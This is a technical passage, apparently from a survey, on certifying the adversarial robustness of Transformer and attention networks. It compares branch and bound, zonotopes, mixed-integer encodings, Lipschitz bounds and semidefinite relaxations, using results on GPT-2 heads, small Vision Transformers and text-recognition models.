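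Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks, meaning it gives a definite answer if it runs long enough. Splitting a ReLU's input at zero makes the function exactly linear on each side, so after enough splits nothing remains to relax. Splitting the inputs of exponentials and products never makes them linear, so for a Transformer, more time tightens the bound but doesn't guarantee an answer.

The verifier can split either the input box or the quantities inside the network. In the earlier example, $q = 2 + x$, $k = x$ and $x$ is in $[-1, 1]$. If the margin is $qk - 2x$, which equals $x^2$, the best product plane gives a lower bound of −1. Splitting $x$ at 0 narrows the intervals for both factors, and each half then gives the true minimum, 0. Splitting $q$ at 2 and leaving the interval for $k$ alone improves the bound less, with the best planes giving −⅓ in each half.

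Splitting the input works well when there are few input variables. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on verifying control systems, makes this point and notes that a GPU can process tens of thousands of subproblems at once. But a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 pixel values, and halving the range of each once would create $2^{3072}$ boxes. For images, splitting a few well-chosen quantities inside the network is more practical.

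The condition that defines a branch can tighten the bound as well. In the branch $y \le p$, the number $y - p$ is never positive, so for any $\beta \ge 0$,

$$\text{margin} \;\ge\; \text{margin} + \beta\,(y - p).$$

A lower bound on the right-hand side over the whole box is therefore valid for the branch. *Beta-CROWN* introduced this bound. The verifier tunes $\beta$ by gradient ascent together with the slopes and doesn't need to solve a linear program for every subproblem.

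### Where to split a Transformer

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* introduces GenBaB, a framework that extends branch and bound to operations other than ReLU. It is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's annual competition in 2023 and 2024. GenBaB splits the ranges of inputs to nonlinear operations, because one input often feeds several operations. For example, a single query coordinate of one patch in ViT-Base appears in 197 products, one for each key, and splitting its range tightens the bounds on all of them.

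GenBaB chooses the splitting point from a table that it computes once per network. For each pair of interval ends on a grid between −5 and 5, it looks for the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower bounds on the two sides. If the quantity being split enters several operations, GenBaB adds up their areas. For an exponential on $[0, 2]$ with midpoint tangents, the area is 2.95 before the split and 0.78 after splitting in the middle. The best point is about 1.16, towards the steeper end, and reduces the area to 0.72. For a product, the area on each side is proportional to the square of that side's width, so the midpoint is best.

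Choosing which quantity to split is harder, since a network has far too many candidates to test each one in full. GenBaB uses a shortcut:

1. During the first verification run, it saves linear bounds on every candidate in terms of the pixels.
2. For a trial split, it updates only the relaxations of the operations directly after the candidate. This gives a bound on the margin that is linear in the candidate.
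3. It substitutes the saved bounds for the candidate and minimises over the box, which gives an estimate of the new bound on the margin.

An older rule for ReLU networks dropped the linear terms after the second step. On a feed-forward network with sine activations, keeping those terms raised the number of certified instances from 9 to 56 out of 100. To save time, GenBaB doesn't recompute the intervals of other quantities after a split, so splitting a query coordinate leaves the key intervals unchanged even if the same pixels determine the query and the keys.

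### What splitting gained

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* tests GenBaB on four small Vision Transformers for CIFAR-10, which contains 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes. The networks have one or two layers, three or six heads and ReLU in the feed-forward part. They also contain squares and square roots, which suggests that they keep the division in layer normalisation. They were trained against PGD attacks with a radius of 1/255, and the test uses the same radius for certification. It excludes images that plain CROWN could certify and those for which PGD found a successful attack. The table shows how many of the remaining images each method certified, with a limit of 300 seconds per image for branch and bound.

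| Layers, heads | Images left | DeepT | α-CROWN | Splitting only ReLUs | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1, 6 | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2, 3 | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2, 6 | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

Across the four networks, GenBaB certified 242 of the 300 images and α-CROWN certified 22. The 300 exclude the easy images, so these counts aren't certified rates for the networks.

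Nearly all of the gain comes from the feed-forward part. Splitting only ReLUs certified 235 images, and also splitting inside attention and normalisation certified seven more. This is probably because the radius is small. As an interval around zero narrows, the gap of a ReLU relaxation shrinks in proportion to the interval's width, while the gap of a product relaxation shrinks with the square of the width. So the ReLUs may account for most of the looseness at 1/255, and attention would matter more at a larger radius. Most Vision Transformers use GELU, which no split makes exactly linear, so the same gain isn't assured for them.

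GenBaB also certified more images than the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues on their three MNIST attention networks. At a radius of about 0.02, it certified 450, 455 and 232 of 500 images on the small, medium and big networks, while the softmax bounds certified 406, 358 and 206. On the big network, α-CROWN without splitting certified only 176. PGD found no adversarial example for 482 images on that network, so more than half of the images that could be robust remain undecided.

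On the attention blocks in *Vertex-Softmax*, branch and bound helped much less. With a limit of 600 seconds per trial, it certified 12 of 24 trials in the first row of the earlier table and 7 of 24 in the second, whereas α-CROWN had certified 12 and 6. Trials took an average of 268 seconds in the first row and 395 in the second. The other trials ran out of time or memory, or stopped for other reasons, without finding a counterexample. Each split can double the number of subproblems, so 20 rounds of splitting can produce about a million.

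### Zonotopes

A zonotope is another way to record how quantities depend on the input. Each quantity is a centre plus multiples of shared noise symbols, each ranging over $[-1, 1]$. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes this as starting at the centre and moving any permitted amount along each of a set of fixed directions. If two quantities contain the same symbol, their dependence on it can cancel. The verifier moves forward through the network once, without going back to the pixels from every layer, which saves a lot of computation.

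DeepT, the verifier from *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, extends the idea to inputs in L1 and L2 balls. A quantity in its multi-norm zonotope has the form

$$y = c + \sum_i a_i \varphi_i + \sum_j b_j \eta_j, \qquad \|\varphi\|_p \le 1, \quad |\eta_j| \le 1.$$

The symbols $\varphi_i$ describe the change to the input and are bounded jointly by one norm, while the $\eta_j$ describe the relaxation errors. By Hölder's inequality, $y$ lies within $\|a\|_q + \|b\|_1$ of $c$. For an L-infinity box, both kinds of symbol are bounded in the same way, so this extension gives no advantage for the image problem in its usual form.

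To bound an attention score, DeepT multiplies the expressions for the query and the key. The result has a constant, some linear terms and some products of two symbols. DeepT keeps the constant and the linear terms, and encloses the rest in an interval, which becomes one new symbol. In the running example, with $x$ as the only symbol,

$$qk = (2 + x)x = 2x + x^2 = 2x + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \eta,$$

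because $x^2$ lies in $[0, 1]$. Subtracting $2x$ leaves $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\eta$, so the lower bound on $qk - 2x$ is 0. That is exact, while the best product plane gave −1. The advantage depends on recognising $x^2$ as a square. A faster rule that only uses $|x \cdot x| \le 1$ gives −1 as well. For $qk$ alone, the zonotope's lower bound is −2, and the plane $L_1$ gives the true minimum of −1. Neither representation is always better.

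One layer of ViT-Base would need 465,708 new symbols, one for each attention score, before softmax begins. Storing how all the token coordinates of the next sub-layer depend on them would take 282 gigabytes. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, explains that verifiers limit the number of symbols by occasionally removing some. DeepT's version, noise-symbol reduction, keeps the symbols with the largest coefficients and, for each quantity, merges the others into one new symbol that no other quantity shares.

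Removing a symbol that several quantities share can lose cancellation between them. Let $y_1 = \eta_1 + 0.1\eta_2$ and $y_2 = \eta_1 - 0.1\eta_2$. Their sum lies in $[-2, 2]$. If the verifier removes $\eta_2$, it gives each quantity its own symbol with coefficient 0.1, and the upper bound on the sum rises to 2.2.

DeepT also uses the fact that attention weights sum to 1. Suppose the zonotopes for one query token's weights add up to $1.02 + 0.05\eta_1 - 0.03\eta_2$. The true sum is 1, so $\eta_1 = -0.4 + 0.6\eta_2$, which lies in $[-1, 0.2]$. This rules out the upper 40% of the symbol's original range, $[-1, 1]$, and tightens the bound on every later quantity that contains $\eta_1$. A pair of linear bounds on each weight has no shared symbols to narrow in this way.

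DeepT can also certify sentences in which every word may be replaced by any of its synonyms. According to the paper's abstract, checking all the combinations one by one would take 100 to 1,000 times as long.

### A factor of 28, or none

DeepT's claim of radii 28 times larger conflicts with the view of Huang and colleagues that it is faster but no more precise. They compare it with the full backsubstitution in Shi and colleagues' 2020 paper. The DeepT abstract doesn't name its baseline, but the baseline was very probably that paper's mixture of forward and backward steps, which could handle larger networks.

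The choice of baseline can't explain the difference on small networks. In the 2020 tests, the radii from the mixture were within 0.2% of those from backsubstitution, so a 28-fold improvement over one would have been almost the same over the other. Both statements can hold only if the large factor comes from deeper networks, where the mixture's radii may fall further below those from backsubstitution and full backsubstitution may be too demanding to run.

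The Vision Transformer results above favour Huang and colleagues' method for shallow networks. Plain CROWN had failed to certify any of the 300 images, and DeepT certified two of them. There is thus little reason to expect DeepT to succeed where CROWN has failed on a network of one or two layers, though it may be one of the few methods that finish on a network of twelve.

### An exact answer for sparsemax

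One can also change the network so that an exact answer comes within reach. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, replace softmax with sparsemax, which subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

$$a_j = \max(s_j - \tau,\, 0), \qquad \text{with } \tau \text{ chosen so that } \sum_j a_j = 1.$$

For the scores $(1, 0.6, -1)$, sparsemax has a threshold of 0.3 and gives the weights $(0.7, 0.3, 0)$, while softmax would give about $(0.55, 0.37, 0.08)$. Sparsemax is piecewise linear, so a solver can represent it exactly with linear constraints and binary variables that record how the scores are ordered and which weights are positive. The products of queries and keys stay in the problem as quadratic constraints. The result is a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program, which a commercial solver handles with its own branch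 and bound.

The solver looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the prediction. If it finishes, it returns the true robust radius, up to its numerical tolerance, and an input that attains it. Liao and colleagues search outwards in rings, for instance first up to a radius of 0.01, then from 0.01 to 0.02. If time runs out, the rings already searched still give a sound lower bound on the robust radius.

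The networks are very small. They predict from one second of driving data whether a car is about to leave its lane. The input has ten time steps with 14 features each, and the Transformer has one layer and two heads. Only the last time step may change. Even so, the program has about 2,500 binary variables. Ring search and tighter intervals reduced the average solving time over five samples from 2,367 to 223 seconds.

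Sparsemax did not reduce accuracy on this task, where the sparsemax network classified 98.3% of cases correctly and its softmax counterpart 98.0%, both without the division in layer normalisation. At a radius of 0.01 in the L1 norm, feed-forward networks of similar size were robust on all 100 samples and the Transformers on 69, although the Transformers were more accurate. The guarantees apply only to networks trained with sparsemax, not to their softmax versions. The encoding also scales badly, because it describes the order of $n$ scores with $n^2$ binary variables. For ViT-Base, the sorting alone would need 1.1 billion variables.

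### Lipschitz bounds

A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. If the margin at the original image is $M$ and the margin function has Lipschitz constant $L$ in the L2 norm, then no change with L2 norm smaller than $M/L$ can flip the prediction. Once $L$ is known, computing a certificate takes one run of the network and one division.

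Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. *CertViT* (2023) cites a proof, and a small example shows why. Suppose a query $q$ attends, with unscaled scores, to two tokens $t$ and $-t$ that serve as both keys and values. The output is $t \tanh(qt)$. Its slope at $q = 0$ is $t^2$, which grows without limit as $t$ increases. *CertViT* therefore replaces inner-product attention with attention based on the distance between queries and keys. It also warns that naively forcing the constants down leaves both accuracy and certified accuracy very low.

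Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025), in *LipShiFT*, avoid the problem by using a variant of ShiftViT, a Vision Transformer that replaces attention with a shift operation. The shift never increases distances, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Menon and colleagues report that this approach scales to larger models and improves on earlier certified results for Transformer-based architectures. The guarantee covers L2 balls, and it is weak for L-infinity boxes. For an image with 150,528 pixel values, the smallest L2 ball that contains a box of radius $\varepsilon$ has radius about $388\varepsilon$, so an L2 certificate of radius 0.5 covers a box of radius about 0.0013, a third of a grey level.

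For standard attention one can still bound the slope near a given image. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives such a local bound, which depends on the matrix of derivatives of softmax,

$$\mathrm{diag}(a) - a a^{\mathsf T}.$$

The norm of the softmax Jacobian is 0 if one token receives all the attention and $1/n$ if $n$ tokens share it equally. Attention is therefore most sensitive when two tokens share it equally, which gives a norm of ½. The paper's training method, JaSMin, penalizes this norm for the worst token in every head and layer. On ViT-Base models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, it considerably reduced the measured local constants and made the networks more resistant to attacks.

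That is evidence of robustness but not a certificate, because the slope can be tiny at one image and large nearby. If two scores differ by 10, the attention weight changes by only 0.000045 per unit of score difference, but at equal scores it changes by 0.25. A certificate needs the largest slope over the whole allowed set, and finding it requires bounds on the attention weights over that set, which is the original problem again. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the subject, still lists limiting the Lipschitz constant of Transformers as an open problem.

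### The methods compared

The last column lists the largest models in the tests discussed so far, and the compute figures come from different hardware and tasks.

| Method | What a positive result proves | Cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attack | The network is not robust | One forward and one backward pass per step | ViT-Base, for attacks in general |
| α-CROWN | The prediction is unchanged in the whole box | 9 to 22 times plain CROWN | Vision Transformer with two layers and six heads |
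| Branch and bound (GenBaB) | The same | Up to 300 seconds per image | Vision Transformer with two layers and six heads |
| Zonotopes (DeepT) | The same, also for L1 and L2 balls | One forward pass with many noise symbols | Text Transformer with twelve layers |
| Mixed-integer encoding | The exact robust radius, for sparsemax only | 223 seconds on average, after speed-ups | One layer, about 1,600 neurons |
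| Global Lipschitz bound (LipShiFT) | An L2 radius, for a network without attention | Special training, then one forward pass per image | ShiftViT variant |
| Local Lipschitz penalty (JaSMin) | Nothing; it makes attacks harder | Extra work during training | ViT-Base |

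## Why bounding one operation at a time stays loose

Tuning planes and splitting cases both take a lot of computation, so it helps to know how much looseness they could ever remove. Salman and colleagues answered part of this question for ReLU networks in 2019. They gave every ReLU its full triangular enclosure and solved the resulting linear programs exactly, which yields the best bound that any method can reach if it encloses each ReLU separately as a function of its own input. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years.

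The exact solutions helped less than one might hope. For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained against attacks at radius 0.1, an exact solver with an hour per image proved that the error under attack was at most 34%. The best separate enclosures proved only a limit of 62%, and a fast linear-bound method proved 71%. At least 27% of the test images were therefore provably robust, but no method of this class could certify them. This limitation matters much less for networks trained to suit linear bounds. For one such network, the enclosures gave 17.2% and the exact answer was 14.5%.

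*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) got past this limit with a tighter relaxation that still treats neurons one at a time. The limit therefore applies to the triangle relaxation, but not to every method that treats neurons individually. It also has little bearing on attention, because the theory behind it assumes layers whose outputs don't share inputs, and every attention weight depends on every score. Ataei's single-author preprint studies the question for attention.

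### A fixed query makes the exact answer easy

Ataei studies one attention head with fixed weights, whose input tokens each vary in their own set. The quantity to bound is the head's output in one chosen direction,

$$F = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} h_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

where $h_j$ is the value of token $j$ in that direction. The gap of a certificate is its distance from the true worst case.

If the query doesn't change, the score and the value of each token are linear functions of that token alone. The output stays at or above a level $t$ for every allowed input exactly when

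$$\min \sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - t) \ge 0.$$

As with listed word substitutions, one can minimise each token's term separately, but each token now ranges over a continuous set. If that set is a box, the token's possible pairs $(s_j, h_j)$ fill a polygon, and the smallest value of $e^{s_j}(h_j - t)$ lies at a corner or at an easily computed point on an edge. The sum of these smallest values falls as $t$ rises, so bisection can find the $t$ at which it is zero. This $t$ is the exact minimum of $F$.

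In an earlier example, one token had score $x$ and coefficient $2 - x$ with $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, and the other had score and coefficient 0. Separate intervals gave a lower bound of 0.269. At $t = 0.731$, the first token's term is smallest at $x = 1$, where it equals 0.731, and the second token's term is $-0.731$. These sum to zero, so the true minimum is 0.731. The method finds the exact minimum because it keeps each token's score and value together. It also returns the input that attains the minimum, so the same computation serves as an attack.

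### Two varying tokens make it hard

Ataei proves that when the query varies together with one key, finding the worst case is NP-hard for tokens in boxes, even with only two tokens and fixed values.

The construction gives the key a value of 1 and the query token a value of 0, and fixes the query token's score with itself at 0. The output is then $1/(1 + e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the score between the two tokens. This function rises with $s$, so the largest output requires the largest score. A small case shows why the largest score is hard to find. Let the query have coordinates $u_1, u_2$ and the key $v_1, v_2$, all in $[-1, 1]$, and let

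$$s = u_1 v_1 + u_1 v_2 + u_2 v_1 - u_2 v_2.$$

The score is linear in each coordinate when the others are fixed, so its maximum occurs with every coordinate at $-1$ or $1$. Each product can take the sign that raises the score, but all four can't do so at once, because they multiply to $(u_1 u_2 v_1 v_2)^2 = 1$, while the required signs (three positive, one negative) multiply to $-1$. At best, three products each raise the score by 1 and the fourth lowers it by 1, so the maximum is 2.

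With more coordinates, finding the best signs means searching exponentially many combinations. The proof uses a known way to encode the maximum cut problem in such a score. This NP-hard problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

Approximating the worst case is also hard. If the score can range over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2, no polynomial-time method can always come within 1/200 of the output's range, unless P = NP. Both results concern the hardest possible heads, and a trained head may be much easier. They also depend on the tokens lying in boxes. For two tokens in balls centred at zero, with fixed values, the worst case is easy to compute, and Ataei leaves the general case for balls open.

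### First-order and second-order accuracy

Since an efficient method can't always be exact, the next best guarantee is a limit on the gap that shrinks with the radius $\rho$ of the perturbation. A certificate has first-order accuracy if its gap is at most a constant times $\rho$, and second-order accuracy if its gap is at most a constant times $\rho^2$. Halving the radius divides this limit by two for first-order accuracy and by four for second-order accuracy.

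The head's output usually moves by an amount proportional to $\rho$, so a first-order certificate can overestimate that movement by the same percentage however small the perturbation is. For a second-order certificate, the percentage goes to zero as $\rho$ shrinks. Cutting the allowed gap to a quarter reduces the radius over which the certificate is guaranteed to meet it to a quarter for a first-order certificate but only to half for a second-order one, so the second-order certificate has the advantage when the required accuracy is high.

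Interval bounds on scores and values are only first-order, meaning the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to the input range. In the two-token example, the gap is 0.095 when $x$ lies in $[-0.1, 0.1]$ and 0.049 when it lies in $[-0.05, 0.05]$. As noted earlier, no method that uses only these intervals can do better in general. Nobody had established the order of linear bounds on attention.

### Separate maxima and a joint maximum

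The score with four products also shows how loose the result can be when a linear-bound verifier bounds each product separately. Any linear upper bound on $u_1 v_1$, whatever its slopes, is at least 1 at the corners $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, where the product is 1. It is therefore also at least 1 at the centre between them, where the product is 0. The same holds for the other three terms, so the four bounds add up to at least 4 when all coordinates are zero, while the true score never exceeds 2.

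Ataei proves a general version. Consider a quantity whose value and gradient are both zero at the original input, so only its curvature matters. Each operation inside it has a largest possible contribution over its own input intervals. A verifier that bounds each operation separately incurs a loss equal to the sum of these maxima, although one input rarely attains them all. The losses add up at the original input because it lies at the centre of every interval. For a single layer of operations, the result holds for any choice of slopes. For several layers, the leading term of the loss is the same if the slopes approach the network's derivatives as the radius shrinks.

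When every operation is a square with a positive coefficient, the quantity being bounded can be written as $\tfrac12 \delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change to the input. On an L2 ball of radius $\rho$, its true maximum is $\tfrac12 \rho^2$ times the largest eigenvalue of $H$. Maximising each operation separately and adding the results gives at least $\tfrac12 \rho^2$ times the sum of all the eigenvalues. The variance inside layer normalisation is an extreme case, where the separate bounds for a token of 768 coordinates add up to 767 times the true maximum.

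That factor would be much smaller for a box. If all 768 coordinates varied independently by up to $\varepsilon$, the variance term could reach $\varepsilon^2$, and separate bounds on the centred coordinates would give almost $4\varepsilon^2$. The gap is smaller because all coordinates can reach their extremes at once in a box, which is impossible in a ball. The large factors for balls therefore shouldn't be assumed for pixel boxes, although the four-product example shows that separate bounds are loose for boxes too.

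### A joint relaxation

To avoid paying for each operation separately, Ataei relaxes the whole head at once. Let the vector $\xi$ contain the changes to all the tokens and all the attention weights. The relaxation introduces a new variable for every product of two entries of $\xi$, collects these variables in a matrix $Y$, and forms the moment matrix

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \xi^{\mathsf T} \\ \xi & Y \end{pmatrix}.$$

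The scores and the head's output are linear functions of $X$, because every product they contain now has its own variable. For an actual input, $Y = \xi\xi^{\mathsf T}$. This condition is not convex, so the relaxation requires only that $X$ is positive semidefinite, meaning $v^{\mathsf T} X v \ge 0$ for every vector $v$. This weaker condition still links the products to each other, and in the four-product example it lowers the upper bound from 4 to $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$, closer to the true maximum of 2.

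Softmax enters through the logarithm of each weight,

$$p_j = s_j - \log \sum_i e^{s_i}, \qquad a_j = e^{p_j}.$$

The condition $a_j \ge e^{p_j}$ is convex, and a solver can impose it exactly using the exponential cone, a standard convex set built from the exponential function. The other half, $a_j \le e^{p_j}$, is not convex, so a chord replaces the exponential. The weights must also sum to 1.

The proof of second-order accuracy compares a solution of the relaxation with the real input given by its token changes. They can differ in three ways:

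- The chord lies above the exponential by at most $w^2/8$ times the weight's upper limit, where $w$ is the width of the interval for $p_j$.
- The variable for a query–key product can differ from the actual product, by an amount proportional to the product of the two tokens' radii.
- The variable for the product of a weight and its own token's change can also differ, by at most half the weight's interval width times the largest change in the token's value.

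Each error is at most a product of two quantities that shrink with $\rho$, so each shrinks at least as fast as $\rho^2$. The last error bound depends on the constraint obtained by multiplying $a_j - \underline{a}_j \ge 0$ by $\overline{a}_j - a_j \ge 0$. When a weaker constraint replaced it on small synthetic heads, the gap shrank roughly as the radius to the power 1.1 to 1.35 instead of 2. Ataei also constructs a head on which the relaxation's gap is of order $\rho^2$, so no better order holds for this relaxation in general.

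Numerical solvers stop slightly short of the optimum, so the bound they report can be invalid. In 230 of 60,154 cases in a preliminary run, the reported bound was below a value that an actual input attained. The method therefore computes a safe bound from the solver's dual solution, with an allowance for rounding. Ataei describes this allowance as generous but acknowledges that it is not a rigorous proof.

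### Tests on GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is a language model with the same number of layers and heads and the same token dimension as ViT-Base. The tests cover all 144 heads on five short sentences. Each layer-normalised token that a head reads can vary within an L2 ball whose radius is a fixed percentage of the token's L2 norm. The tests bound the head's output along its original direction.

The next table gives the median gap as a percentage of the output's full range over the allowed set. The query token attends to five tokens, including itself. The greedy bound is the first-order certificate that moves attention to the tokens with the largest values.

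| Query | Radius | Greedy bound | CROWN | α-CROWN | Joint relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 17.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.39 |
| Fixed | 0.5% | 18.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Fixed | 1% | 19.3 | 11.3 | 9.0 | 2.2 |
| Fixed | 2% | 21.5 | 25.5 | 19.9 | 4.8 |
| Varying | 0.1% | 20.5 | 8.3 | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| Varying | 0.2% | 21.3 | 18.6 | 15.9 | 1.9 |
| Varying | 0.5% | 23.3 | 63.6 | 52.7 | 4.8 |
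| Varying | 1% | 26.9 | 217 | 172 | 9.8 |

The joint relaxation was tighter than both linear methods in all 5,760 cases, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. The linear bounds still behaved like second-order certificates here, since their gaps shrank at least as fast as $\rho^2$, but with a larger constant. Tuning α-CROWN for up to 500 steps changed the typical ratio by less than 0.1%, which is consistent with the argument about separate maxima.

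With a varying query and a radius of 1%, CROWN's gap was about eight times that of the greedy bound, which is quick to compute. At the smallest radii, CROWN had the smaller gap, so it would make sense for a verifier to run both and keep the tighter bound, much as Vertex-CROWN combines two bounds.

CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per case and α-CROWN took 0.2 to 0.7. The joint relaxation took a median of 10 seconds with a fixed query and 22 with a varying one. With a varying query, the median rose to 115 seconds for nine tokens and 382 for 13. But the exact method took a median of only 0.13 seconds for a fixed query, so there is little reason to use α-CROWN or the joint relaxation in that case.

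Splitting the score intervals tightened the joint relaxation further. On one sentence at a radius of 1%, with 24 solves per head, the median gap between the certificate and the best attack fell from 8.7% to 2.0% of the output's range.

In another test, Ataei measured the excess from separate maxima across a whole GPT-2 block, including its normalisations and feed-forward part. After subtracting the block's linear approximation, Ataei bounded the curved remainder in the direction that most affects a head in the next block. Over 132 cases, the sum of separate maxima was 33 to 722 times the joint maximum, with a median of 140. At the two smaller radii, CROWN's bound was 1.3 to 2.3 times that sum. These factors apply only to the curved remainder. At a small radius, most of the block's output change is linear, and linear bounds lose far less there.

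### Whether softmax is to blame

*Vertex-Softmax* opens by claiming that Transformers are harder to verify than feed-forward networks and that "softmax attention is the reason", whereas Ataei writes that softmax is not what makes certification hard. But the two papers agree on the mathematics. If the scores vary independently in a box and the values are fixed, sorting finds the exact worst case, which Ataei cites as evidence that softmax alone is easy. *Vertex-Softmax* names correlated scores and the link between scores and values among the sources of looseness that its solver can't remove.

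Most of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "hard": that an exact answer takes a long time to compute, or that existing verifiers give loose bounds. An operation can be easy to optimise exactly and still cause a lot of looseness if a verifier relaxes it badly. The small comparison by Liu and colleagues supports this, since better softmax bounds helped more than better planes for the products.

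NP-hardness also can't explain why attention is harder than a feed-forward network, because verifying ReLU networks is already NP-complete. On GPT-2, something besides the product of query and key contributes to the looseness. With the query fixed, every score is linear in the perturbed tokens, yet CROWN's gap was still more than four times that of the joint relaxation. In the block test, with softmax counted as one operation, the feed-forward activations and the products of weights and values accounted for 79% to 92% of the separate maxima, and the largest source was not the main cause proposed in either paper.

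They differ on where further progress can come from. An exact softmax solver that receives only intervals is limited to first-order accuracy once the values vary, so it should help most at larger radii. This fits the earlier Fashion-MNIST comparison.

### From one head to a Vision Transformer

None of these tests certifies an image classifier, or even a complete prediction by GPT-2. They bound one head at a time, starting from tokens that have already passed through layer normalisation, so the certificates don't have to bound that step's division. The tests also let the tokens vary independently, but after the first attention layer of a real network, each token depends on all the patches. Bounding the heads separately and adding the results would again replace a joint maximum with a sum of separate maxima, one per head.

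Computing time and memory are further obstacles. For balls, the moment matrix has 193 rows per token plus one extra row, which gives 2,510 rows for 13 tokens and 38,022 for the 197 tokens of ViT-Base. The measured times grew roughly with the cube of this size. At that rate, one query token in one head of ViT-Base would take about 15 days, if the matrix fitted in memory. A pixel box could need a larger matrix, because the reduction to 193 rows per token relies on balls.

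Ataei describes a sparser version that replaces the large matrix with one small matrix per key. This version keeps the second-order guarantee, and its size grows only linearly with the number of tokens, but the paper doesn't test how much accuracy it loses.

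## Judging a certificate: what has been shown on image models

Verifiers have certified complete image models with softmax attention, but only ones much smaller than ViT-Base. Besides the tests by Wei and colleagues and those of GenBaB, the main results come from a Vision Transformer for reading text, a group of one-layer models and a yearly competition between verifiers. The percentages of images certified are hard to compare because each study counts different images and simplifies the network differently.

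### A Vision Transformer that reads text

Shao and colleagues certify networks that recognize a word in a photograph. Their Vision Transformer has five layers and about 700,000 parameters. It outputs a sequence of labels from 42 classes, which include letters, digits, punctuation and special markers. An end marker shows where the word stops, and a certificate has to show that no label changes up to and including that marker. For a five-letter word, this requires at least $6 \cdot 41 = 246$ margins, compared with nine for a digit classifier.

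The networks learned from 14.4 million synthetic word images. Shao and colleagues then took six collections of real images and tried to certify the first 200 images in each that the network read correctly. These are the certified rates in per cent:

| Dataset | Source of the images | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIIT5K | Web image search | 97.5 | 75.0 | 57.5 | 24.0 |
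| IC13 | Digital graphics | 98.5 | 87.0 | 74.5 | 41.5 |
| IC15 | Wearable camera | 95.5 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 11.5 |
| SVT | Street photographs | 97.5 | 65.5 | 58.5 | 29.5 |
| SVTP | Street photographs taken at an angle | 96.0 | 61.5 | 43.0 | 21.5 |
| CUTE | Photographs, many with curved text | 96.5 | 79.5 | 58.0 | 27.0 |

The paper doesn't state the pixel scale. The four radii allow changes of 0.26, 0.77, 1.3 and 2.6 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and half as much if they run from −1 to 1. With only 200 images per dataset, chance can easily move a rate near 50% by seven percentage points, so small differences between datasets mean little.

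### Recurrent models, depth and training

For comparison, Shao and colleagues certified two older designs with LSTM (long short-term memory) layers, which process a sequence one step at a time. One has a single LSTM layer and a CTC decoder, which picks a label at every step and then removes repeats and blanks. The other has two LSTM layers and uses attention to choose each letter. The next table shows the published rates averaged over the six datasets, including those for Vision Transformers with four and six layers.

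| Model | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with CTC decoder | 96.8 | 72.7 | 39.5 | — |
| LSTM with attention decoder | 90.7 | 59.8 | 29.3 | — |
| Vision Transformer, 4 layers | 97.1 | 72.2 | 56.2 | 26.9 |
| Vision Transformer, 5 layers | 96.9 | 71.2 | 55.4 | 25.8 |
| Vision Transformer, 6 layers | 92.5 | 61.1 | 43.3 | 18.1 |

The five-layer Vision Transformer clearly beats the CTC model only at 0.005 and is slightly behind it at 0.003. Shao and colleagues attribute the steeper drop of the LSTM models to the structure of the LSTM layer. Each step multiplies two quantities that have both passed through activation functions, and the verifier unrolls the steps into a deep network, where loose bounds build up. The certified rates of both LSTM models fall sharply for texts longer than nine characters. The rate of the Vision Transformer, which predicts all labels in parallel,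 falls less. Certifying it takes 14 seconds per image on average, compared with 49 for the CTC model and 92 for the attention decoder.

The comparison isn't purely about architecture, though. The models differ in size and accuracy, and they probably don't read the same 200 images correctly.

Adding a fifth layer hardly changes the averages, but adding a sixth lowers them by 4 to 12 points. Shao and colleagues attribute the drop to errors that compound with depth. That is plausible, but each depth is a separately trained network, and the six-layer one may itself be less robust. Attacking all three networks would have helped to separate the two explanations.

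The training method also affects the certified rate. Shao and colleagues trained networks on images altered by a ten-step PGD attack, varying the attack's radius from 0 to 0.1, and certified the networks at a radius of 0.003. Stronger attacks during training raised the certified rate but lowered accuracy. For the Vision Transformer, a training radius of about 0.025, roughly eight times the certified radius, gave the best compromise. Beyond that, its certified rate stopped rising and its accuracy fell sharply. For the LSTM models, the best training radius was about 0.05. Shao and colleagues don't say which training radius they used for the networks in their main table.

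The Vision Transformer first trained on unaltered images, which made the later training more stable. The paper gives the length of this phase as 20,000 epochs, but the unit must be iterations, because all 100,000 iterations of training cover the data fewer than four times.

Shao and colleagues also tried to certify rotations but failed on every image. Their method gives each pixel an interval containing its value at every permitted angle, and these intervals are too wide to be useful. Splitting the range of angles finely enough could take weeks per image.

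### One-layer models on standard datasets

The image models in *Vertex-Softmax* have a single attention layer. The paper uses pixel values from 0 to 1 and clips each pixel's interval to that range, so a radius of 0.03 means 7.65 grey levels. Its simplest models consist of attention followed by a linear classifier. On MNIST, patches of 7 × 7 pixels give 16 tokens and patches of 4 × 4 give 49. The rates are percentages of correctly classified images:

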